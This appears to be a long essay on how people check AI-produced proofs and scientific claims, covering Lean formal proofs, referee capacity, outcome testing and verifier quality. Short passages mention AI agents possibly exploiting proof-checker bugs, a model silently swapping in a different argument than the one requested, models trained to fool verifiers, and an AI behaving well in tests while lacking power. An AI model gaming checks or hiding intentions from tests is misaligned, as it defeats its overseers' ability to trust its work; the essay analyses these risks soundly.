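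Readers disagreed about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, told Scientific American that some of the texts were AI slop and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the papers he had seen cited other authors better than earlier AI work did. Melissa Lee, of Monash University, wrote that a senior colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, he would have rejected it immediately if he had been the referee. Rejecting the paper would be reasonable, but it would not settle whether the theorem is true.

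Lee also asked ChatGPT about one of the prominent results. GPT-5.6 Sol's response was that the result was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The response included no specific error that a specialist could confirm.

By the end of November the figures were still three withdrawals and about 42% of the results formalised, though mathematicians had also reported corrections to papers whose conclusions had failed. There seems to be no public count of the results that people have confirmed by reading them. Andrew Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. A record of its failures, including any wrong proofs that OpenAI discarded, would help a referee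 decide how sceptical to be of the published proofs.

The June round used 60 referee-days to check 39 answers, or about a day and a half for each. At that rate, checking all 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 referee-days, which is 37 days for the same thirty people. Mathematicians could find that much time between them, but the work would probably take much longer, since many of the manuscripts may be longer than 12 pages. Matching referees to problems would also be hard, because three specialists for each of 372 problems makes 1,116 places to fill, and First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to fill thirty.

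### The mathematicians' advisory group

OpenAI had already set up a body that might have organised such a check. In September, after OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, 25 Fields medallists signed a statement criticising how AI companies were working with mathematicians. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that OpenAI then announced an independent group to help with the review and publication of new results. The group, now called the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, has no say over how fast OpenAI pursues new results. One member, Martin Hairer, had signed the medallists' statement.

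On 29 September the group recommended that AI companies disclose more about how they obtain their results, including which model they used. OpenAI consulted it before releasing the 722 manuscripts, but according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group has not endorsed the findings. It advises on publication and has not taken on the job of refereeing the manuscripts.

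Some mathematicians would rather not help check AI proofs. The Association for Human Mathematics called the October release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. If many of them agreed, fewer qualified people would be willing to judge the proofs.

### The Yang–Mills committee

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four known fundamental forces. The prize problem about it requires a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and a proof that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have proved only that the theory exists. A model wrote the proof by 9 September, according to the company's account, which is quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department. OpenAI then waited until 16 October for a Lean version and announced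 the result ten days later.

OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof only to its committee of five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Троицкий вариант's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) names the other four as Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. Jaffe co-wrote the essay that describes the prize problem, so the committee had ample expertise.

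On 10 November, 15 days after the announcement, the committee said it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages. They could not have read that much carefully in that time, since one person working at the pace of First Proof's referees would need between 49 and 74 working days.

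The proof stayed private at first, although the mathematicians' advisory group called for its immediate release. After about a month the committee gave in to the criticism and published it with its own assessments. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, says the assessments mainly check that the Lean version matches the claims in words. The material also covers two theories that include matter particles, and the post calls the assessments of these highly incomplete. The post's author denies that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. He also objects to the company calling one of these theories "a unified completion of the Standard Model", since it has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model of particle physics.

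Lean has checked a formal proof. Five leading physicists accept that the formal statement matches the existence problem, but at least one informed critic disputes this. Nobody has claimed to understand the whole argument, though anyone can now try to read it.

The committee defended its secrecy by saying it had a responsibility to check the claim carefully before distributing it. In reply, a commenter on the blog made the good point that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so withholding the proof only stopped other people from challenging it. For about a month, only five people could judge the written proof, because OpenAI and the committee had chosen to restrict access to it.

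### People, time and readable writing

| Case | Who checked | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February | Mathematicians on an online forum | No fixed period | Perhaps 8 of 10 problems solved, at least in part |
| Unit distance, May | Litt, then eight more mathematicians | Litt: "not long" | The proof is valid, and the nine simplified it |
| First Proof, June | 30 referees | Two days | 7 of 10 problems solved by some system |
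| First Proof, October | 30 reviewers | Two days | All 10 problems solved by some system |
| 722 manuscripts, October | Lean for about 42% of results, scattered readers for the rest | Unfinished | 3 withdrawn and 14 revised in the first days |
| Yang–Mills, October | Lean and five physicists | 15 days after the announcement | The formal statement matches the existence problem, though a critic disagrees |

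There can be too few judges because few people have the expertise, because those who do lack time, or because the proofs are badly written. Training more specialists would help with the first problem, but it takes years. If experts lack time, AI companies can release fewer results at once and pay referees, as First Proof does. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Bad writing is the producer's responsibility, and AI companies can use some of their computing power to explain their proofs.

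Little of the evidence from 2026 suggests a shortage of people who can check AI proofs. First Proof is a poor test of this because mathematicians had already solved every problem on it, so each problem had at least one competent judge. The unit distance disproof is a better test because nobody had solved the problem before, yet OpenAI still found a specialist who could check the answer quickly.

Mathematicians clearly had too little time to check the 722 manuscripts, and bad writing made the shortage worse. A mathematician with a free afternoon might check a clear ten-page proof but give up on an unclear one, as Lee's colleague did. The 166-page Navier–Stokes paper was also hard to read. Mathematicians believed it was correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it "is not written for humans". First Proof's scores for exposition suggest that the best systems still write badly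 even when they are right, so for now good explanations may need people as well as computing power.

The Yang–Mills proof is the most likely case of a real shortage of people able to check the work. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, of Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that he believed ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. Very few people seem to have mastered these techniques, and a clearer text would not quickly increase their number. But the proof is also extremely long, and the five physicists had little time, so all three explanations fit. To test them, someone could do for Yang–Mills what nine mathematicians did for unit distances, and give specialists a short, clear version and several months to study it. If they still could not judge the proof, the difficulty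 of the mathematics would be the obstacle.

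## Computer-checked proofs and what people must still judge

The five physicists who assessed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof relied on Lean, a *proof assistant*, to check the argument and spent their own effort on whether the formal statement matched the problem. Proof assistants can check a proof that nobody has read, which makes them the most promising replacement for judges who can no longer follow the work. But people still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean.

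### What Lean confirms

This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem sum_order (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem and states that adding two natural numbers, *a* and *b*, in either order gives the same result. (In Lean, the natural numbers are the whole numbers from 0 up.) The second line proves this by applying an earlier theorem, `Nat.add_comm`, to *a* and *b*. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, substitutes *a* and *b* into the earlier theorem and confirms that the result is exactly the statement on the first line. If the second line ended in `b a`, the result would be *b* + *a* = *a* + *b*, and Lean would reject the proof, although any reader could see that the two equations are equivalent.

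The kernel checks a proof of millions of lines the same way it checks a short one, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Anyone who relies on the result is trusting the kernel, the axioms and the statement.

The *axioms* are the assumptions a proof starts from. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. An author could add the theorem itself as a fourth axiom and "prove" it in one line, but Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

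The kernel also doesn't check whether a statement's name matches its meaning. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated formula, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, even if it has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis.

The kernel can have bugs too. Leonardo de Moura writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very good at finding them, and Lean's developers published two reports on such bugs in August 2026. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an agent try this unless asked to.

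Lean's developers recommend checking important proofs with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. The kernel con-leche, which Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's supervision, comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and doesn't rule out faults in the software that runs con-leche.

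Before AI systems wrote proofs in Lean, formalisation took people years. Thomas Hales and his collaborators spent more than a decade on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which they finished in 2014 using two other proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Hales's aim was to convince the world that his proof was correct. In August 2026, Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic reports that the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

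### The Riemann hypothesis

The most extreme case so far is Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeros of the zeta function. For numbers greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians have extended it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as possible.

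According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), Alpöge worked on the proof with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. On 20 November he released 175,187 files of Lean code and a four-page statement, but no ordinary paper. Even he could not vouch for the proof by reading it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

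Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Anthropic declined to comment on the announcement. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier result, in which Claude raised the known minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. For that result, the company published a paper, a short note for experts and a Lean proof, and two outside specialists examined the paper. In November, volunteers checked the newer claim in public.

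The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why they had "full confidence" in the proof within a day. Human experts review what goes into Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which already contained a one-line statement of the hypothesis: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is not 1 or a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The number 1 is excluded because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives the zeta function a value at 1, where it is really undefined.

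Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained this statement and imported only Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in the file. This rules out the trick of redefining `riemannZeta`, Mathlib's name for the zeta function, somewhere in the 17 million lines.

Sutherland (2026) records the other checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All the files compiled, and the proof used only the three standard axioms. A kernel called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on a large computer, and con-leche accepted it in about three. A third kernel, lean4lean, accepted every file, though five of them needed more computing steps than its default limit allows. Older versions of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they could not handle one construction in it. Two of these kernels checked a raw copy of the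 proof, about 62 gigabytes of data with no code that could interfere with them. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own checks at the University of Waterloo also finished without errors.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, with Claude's help, cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People can shorten a proof safely without fully understanding it, because the kernel rejects any version with a missing step. At ten seconds a line, one person could read the short version in about 26 working days. But the compressed lines are probably harder to read, and someone could read every line without understanding the argument.

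By early December people had begun to explain the proof. Michael Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with several AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen assumptions that it does not prove. Two other accounts each run to more than 1,000 pages, and AI wrote much of both. MeteoWeb describes a six-page note by Olga Holtz, of the University of California, Berkeley, that sets out the core of the argument. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, had not decided whether to award it.

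Root.cz reports that critics had raised points of terminology and technique but found no serious error. For the proof to be wrong, several independent kernels would have to share a fault, or Mathlib's definition of the zeta function would have to be wrong without any of its reviewers noticing. Both seem very unlikely. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

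A later result is less secure. On 29 November the AI company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to zeta functions of other number systems. Its Lean code passes its checks but takes three published theorems as extra axioms. The kernel accepts axioms without proof, so somebody still has to confirm that these three match the published theorems.

### A correct theorem with an unchecked paper

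*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that when a company publishes both a paper and a Lean proof, Lean may not have checked the paper, though readers may assume it has. The simplest example is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof, which said that the expression equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and that neither factor is negative in that range.

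The claim is true, but the proof is wrong. At *x* = 0 the original expression is 1, but the factorised one is −1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which cannot be negative in that range because a square is never negative and *x* + 1 is at least zero. When Bastounis and colleagues asked the model to write the wrong argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the code. Someone who saw only the written proof and was told that Lean had accepted the code might believe the false factorisation.

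This happens because an AI system keeps revising its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and nothing in this process rewards keeping the original argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same problem in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down after a finite time. In September OpenAI announced that its model had proved that it can when an outside force acts on the fluid. The company published a paper and Lean code.

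Lemma 8.6 of the paper solves for an unknown function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is a known function *F*. To bound the first *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper uses a bound on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs a bound on the first *m* + 5.

The extra derivative in the Lean theorem comes from an estimate that splits *F* into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k*. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|, and each further derivative of *F* that has a bound shrinks the estimate for the wave by about the same factor. With four further derivatives, one cancels the enlargement, and the other three leave terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³. The sum of these terms over all pairs of whole numbers is finite, which is enough for the proof. The Lean code instead uses terms that shrink like the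 fourth power, so it needs a fifth derivative. Both calculations are valid, but the Lean theorem is weaker because it requires more information about *F* for the same conclusion. In a second estimate, which concerns pressure, the bound and the method of proof differ from the paper's.

These mismatches don't cast doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof uses its own weaker estimates throughout and the kernel has confirmed that they are enough. The paper may also be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim either way. But Lean has not checked the paper's version of Lemma 8.6, so a mathematician who wanted to apply it to a function with only four extra derivatives would have to check the paper's argument herself.

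OpenAI says the code contains formalisations of "the results presented in" its two papers on fluid equations. This is fair if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it means every lemma.

AI can help find such mismatches. Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected Lemma 8.6, and it identified the extra derivative in less than four minutes. But they had told it where to look, and they describe checking the examples by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

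They also prove that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than deciding whether programs halt. The meaning of a phrase can depend on an unsolved problem. For example, "the smallest odd perfect number" refers to something only if an odd perfect number exists, and nobody knows whether one does. But the theorem applies to a program that must handle every text, while a judge has to check only one, so it is less worrying than the mismatches they found in a real proof.

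### Who can read the statement

People still have to decide whether a formal statement is a *faithful translation*, meaning that it is equivalent to the original. This needs far less expertise than following the proof, but people still get it wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard thinks any mathematician who knows Lean would notice the error.

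A company can also publish a correct formalisation of something other than the main result. Buzzard counts about 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects it published before some of the formalisations were complete.

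Nobody has counted the people who can read a formal statement, but the bell-curve model gives a rough estimate. Suppose that following a proof takes someone at least three standard deviations above the average specialist, which is about 14 people in a field of 10,000. If an average specialist can judge the statement, 5,000 people can do so with someone to explain the notation. If they must read Lean themselves and one in ten can, the number falls to 500. Roughly 35 to 350 times as many people can then judge the statement as can follow the proof. The assumption that an average specialist can judge the statement fits the Riemann hypothesis, which takes one line to state and uses definitions that students of number theory learn.

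Some of these people can also help build the proof. Peter Scholze, one of the mathematicians who disputed Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, had lingering doubts about a difficult proof of his own. According to slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team formalised the proof, found only minor mistakes and simplified it, without fully understanding it.

When a statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, the number of people who can judge it is much closer to the number who can follow the proof. If judging the definitions requires a specialist who reads Lean and is two standard deviations above the average, only about 23 people qualify, compared with 14 who can follow the proof.

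The time needed also grows. Buzzard's example is the Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Its Lean statement currently depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. At one minute a line, a judge would need at least four working weeks just to learn what the theorem is.

### Subjects without trusted definitions

Mathlib lacks many definitions that current research needs. One is the cycle class map, which is needed for the Hodge conjecture and turns geometric pieces of a shape into algebraic data. Mathlib also lacks most of the 26 sporadic groups, which are the exceptional finite simple groups. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups.

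Until recently, most of algebraic geometry was missing from formalised mathematics. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's AI agents have now translated the Stacks Project, a standard reference work of about 7,650 pages, into roughly 16 million lines of Lean. De Moura notes that Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, has more than 3 million lines, compared with Mathlib's 2.5 million. AI can therefore supply definitions quickly, but people still have to judge them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but fear that doing it badly would cause lasting damage.

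In a computer-checked proof, people need to judge the definitions used in the theorem's final statement, but not those used only in the proof. In Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude wrote the intermediate definitions and checked them with other copies of Claude. A badly chosen one could have made the proof harder to find, but it could not have made the theorem false, because the final statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. When the final statement uses new definitions, as the Hodge conjecture does, an error in any of them can change what the theorem means.

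Axiom has also formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists every such group. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, and he considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But if the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, it would still be true with an entry that doesn't belong there, so the proof would not reveal that mistake.

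People can also test a definition by proving known facts about it. Mathlib contains a proof that its zeta function equals π²/6 at 2, a test that a careless definition would probably fail. New theories are harder to test this way, because there may be few facts about them that everyone accepts.

Lean's slides list Mochizuki's theory among the subjects of formalisation projects, and formalising it could settle part of his dispute with Scholze and Stix. The abc conjecture is about whole numbers, so a complete Lean proof would establish it whatever anyone thought of the theory behind it. But if the formalisation failed at Corollary 3.12, Mochizuki could reply that the definitions did not capture his theory, and very few people could judge whether he was right.

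## Experiments and outcomes as the judge

Lean can settle a question only after somebody has stated it in a formal language. Nobody can state most claims about medicines or materials that way, but people can often test them. *Outcome validation* means judging a claim by the result of a test, without relying on the argument for it.

### How chess engines get their ratings

Chess programs, usually called engines, have been stronger than every human player for about twenty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. The last major match between a champion and a computer was in 2006, when Vladimir Kramnik lost to the program Deep Fritz. People can still tell which engines are best by having them play each other and counting the wins.

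In November 2026 the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, had a rating of 2823, and the best engine, Stockfish, had one of about 3650. In the Elo system, which produces these numbers, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If both ratings were on one scale, Carlsen would score less than one point in 100 games against Stockfish. The real gap is uncertain, because engines earn their ratings against other engines and almost never play people.

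Stockfish's developers report that version 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18. A 44-point gain means scoring about 56% against the older version, and a few hundred games are enough to show the difference. A two-point gain changes the score by only 0.3 percentage points. If no games were drawn, it would take about 120,000 games to tell such a gain from luck. Even a grandmaster could hardly notice it by studying the moves. But volunteers' computers have played more than ten billion test games for Stockfish, and its developers use the results to decide whether to keep each change.

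The developers can work this way because the rules of chess never change, a game costs almost nothing and takes little time, and nobody disputes who won. Results are weaker evidence of whether a single move was good. An engine may win despite a bad move, and AlphaGo might have won without move 37. Complete tables showing whether each move wins, draws or loses exist only for chess positions with seven pieces or fewer.

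### Four conditions

Most professional work is less convenient to test than chess. Outcome validation works well when four conditions hold:

- Somebody states a prediction before anyone knows the result, so that nobody can adjust the claim to fit it.
- People can afford to run the test, and preferably to repeat it.
- The result arrives while it can still affect a decision.
- People agree on how to read the measurement.

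Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that most recent AI discoveries came in areas where checking is relatively fast, such as mathematics. This is what Wei's rule would predict. Results in the life sciences are more complex and expensive to verify.

Protein structure is an exception in biology, largely thanks to a contest called CASP. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, CASP's organisers have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have found or are about to find but have not published. Contestants predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

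The main score averages the percentages of the predicted chain that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the measured position. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory work. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest proteins its median was 87, whereas the best scores had been around 40 or lower until 2016.

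CASP meets all four conditions, but it depends on experiments that other laboratories were already doing for their own reasons. Its score also covers only a protein's shape. Biologists who want to know what the protein does, or whether a drug will work on it, need other experiments.

### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

In February 2025 Google announced AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question his group had spent about a decade answering. Within two days, the system's top hypothesis was that these pieces of DNA take tails from various viruses that infect bacteria, which lets them enter more species. Penadés's group had already confirmed this in experiments it had not yet published.

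This was a good test in one respect, because the answer existed but the system could not look it up. However, New Scientist reported the following month that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same group that already described how these pieces of DNA steal viral tails. The experiments show that the hypothesis is right, but not how much of it the system worked out for itself.

In May 2025 FutureHouse described a system called Robin that proposed treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In this disease, cells at the back of the eye may become worse at clearing away debris. Robin suggested drugs that might help them, people tested the drugs on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the data and suggested more. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. FutureHouse says the project took two and a half months from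 the first idea to the finished paper. The tests showed that the cells cleared more debris, but it would take a clinical trial to show whether patients keep their sight.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced a discovery from the company's new biology laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed that, in some viruses that infect bacteria, a row of short repeated DNA sequences sits beside two genes, one for the enzyme and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

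Anthropic named the system ART and does not yet know what it does. The company's first experiments suggest that ART might be programmable, like CRISPR. Outcomes provide little basis for judging the work until someone predicts a specific function, such as cutting DNA at a chosen place, and tests for it.

The public argument has been about who found the system, which no experiment on the enzyme can settle. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claims only the wider system as new. A researcher at the University of Copenhagen disputes that claim too. He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its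 own?* (2026). Finding out whether Claude drew on that research would require examining its training data and the team's conversations with it. Hindustan Times reports that a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system, so experts may also disagree about how much of ART is new.

### The A-Lab's materials

Experts can still disagree about an experiment that meets the first three conditions. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic compounds. In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of the 58 it attempted. Calculations had predicted the compounds' structures beforehand. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from X-ray measurements.

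In 2024 Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues published a re-examination of the data and concluded that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. They disputed the identification of what the robots had made, not that the robots had made something.

Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at an angle that depends on the distance between the layers. With the usual copper X-ray source, layers 4 ångströms apart produce a peak at about 22 degrees, and a pattern that repeats every 8 ångströms produces another at about 11 degrees. Suppose a calculation predicts a new compound in which layers of two metals alternate, with each layer 4 ångströms from the next. The pattern then repeats every 8 ångströms, so the peak at 11 degrees should appear. If the metals are mixed at random in every layer, the layers are alike on average and that peak is missing, though the rest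 of the measurement may look almost the same.

A program that scores the overall match can identify a sample as a new compound when it is actually a known mixed one. Leeman and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably errors of this kind. Ceder replied that a person could analyse the samples better than the software had, but that the project aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

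In this case, the judges checked the measurement instead of the prediction. Specialists could still read the X-ray data, and they found the problem within weeks of publication. If AI systems run thousands of such experiments, somebody has to read all the results, and laboratories would face the same shortage of judges' time that mathematicians faced in October.

### A ten-year trial

Results can also arrive too late. Suppose an AI system proposes a drug and predicts that it will reduce the share of patients who have a heart attack within ten years from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual statistical standard, a trial must follow about 3,200 patients on the drug and 3,200 on a placebo for ten years. If developers replace their best model every four months, 30 newer models will have appeared by the time the trial ends. The result will still be useful to patients,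 but it will provide little evidence about whether to trust the newest model's proposals.

A shorter trial needs more patients. Only about 1% of patients on the placebo would have a heart attack in the first year, so a one-year trial would need about 31,000 patients in each group, nearly ten times as many as the longer trial. Even then, it would detect the benefit only if the drug worked from the start.

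| Case | Prediction stated first | Time for one result | Reading the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes, that the new version is stronger | Minutes per game | Undisputed |
| CASP | Yes, a full structure | Months, but other laboratories do the work | A formula |
| Co-scientist and bacteria | Yes, though an earlier paper contained much of it | The experiments were already done | Clear on the biology, unclear on the system's contribution |
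| Robin and ripasudil | Yes, for cells in a dish | Weeks for cells, years for patients | Clear for cells only |
| ART enzyme system | No specific function yet | Unknown | Experts dispute who found it |
| A-Lab | Yes, a calculated structure | Days | Chemists dispute what the lab made |
| Heart drug | Yes | Ten years | Clear, if the trial is large enough |

### Passing a test for the wrong reason

Researchers often avoid a long wait by measuring something that changes sooner. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were linked to a higher risk of death. In a large American trial, researchers first confirmed that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats in the patients they enrolled, then gave some of these patients the drugs and others a placebo. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on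 the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo, so the drugs were killing patients even though they suppressed irregular heartbeats.

A claim can also pass by luck. If 1,000 useless drugs each go through one trial at the usual standard, about 25 will appear to help. On average, fewer than one of those 25 would pass a second trial. Stockfish's developers can easily repeat a test, but a hospital often cannot. AI systems can also propose drugs much faster than anyone can run second trials.

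Side effects are harder still, because a trial may be too small to show them. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is about a 5% chance that none of them will be harmed. If a million people then take it, about 1,000 will be. Larger trials help only with harms that somebody looks for. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in 1957, helped people sleep, but it also damaged more than 10,000 babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Someone who knew the chemistry could not have predicted this reliably either, so the case is an argument for testing more outcomes as well as for keeping expert judges.

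Some claims are too dangerous to test directly. Nobody should release an altered virus to find out whether it spreads. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 while its operators were running a safety test. People usually try a smaller or simulated version first, but somebody has to judge whether it resembles the real one. This is especially hard for the claim that an AI system will not harm its operators once it has the power to do so, because a system that meant to cause harm might behave well in every test where it lacked that power.

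### Training models on results

So far, people have used results to judge finished work, but developers can also train models on them. Like Wei, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) argue in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. They call anything that scores a claim a *verifier*. A good verifier must be sound, meaning its scores follow the truth. Checking an answer with it must take much less work than producing one, and it must be hard to fool, even for a model trained to fool it. They think enough training will teach models to fool human raters and AI judges, so they want models to learn from what actually happens.

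The argument for soundness starts with a developer who generates *N* answers and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. In a simple model where scores and true quality both follow bell curves, with correlation ρ, the expected quality of the chosen answer is ρ times the expected highest score, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. If ρ is 0.5, on average half of the chosen answer's lead in score reflects quality and the rest is noise, so choosing by score brings half the improvement a perfect verifier would.

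A weaker verifier can match a perfect one by choosing from more answers, but it may need many more. A perfect verifier choosing from ten answers picks one that is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A verifier whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the answers' true quality would need nearly 600 answers to do as well. Reddy and Karmakar found that the formula behind these figures did not predict the behaviour of real AI judges, some of which picked good answers despite a low correlation. In their tests, though, better verifiers generally did get more out of the same computing power.

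They also showed that giving a weak verifier more candidates can make the results worse. In one experiment, the task was to find a short program that turned given inputs into given outputs. When a verifier that ran the programs chose from 2,048 candidates, the chosen program matched 83% of the outputs on average. A verifier that judged only which operations a program contained did best with about 512 candidates. With 2,048, it picked programs that matched only 10%, although its own scores kept rising, because the larger search had found more wrong programs that looked right.

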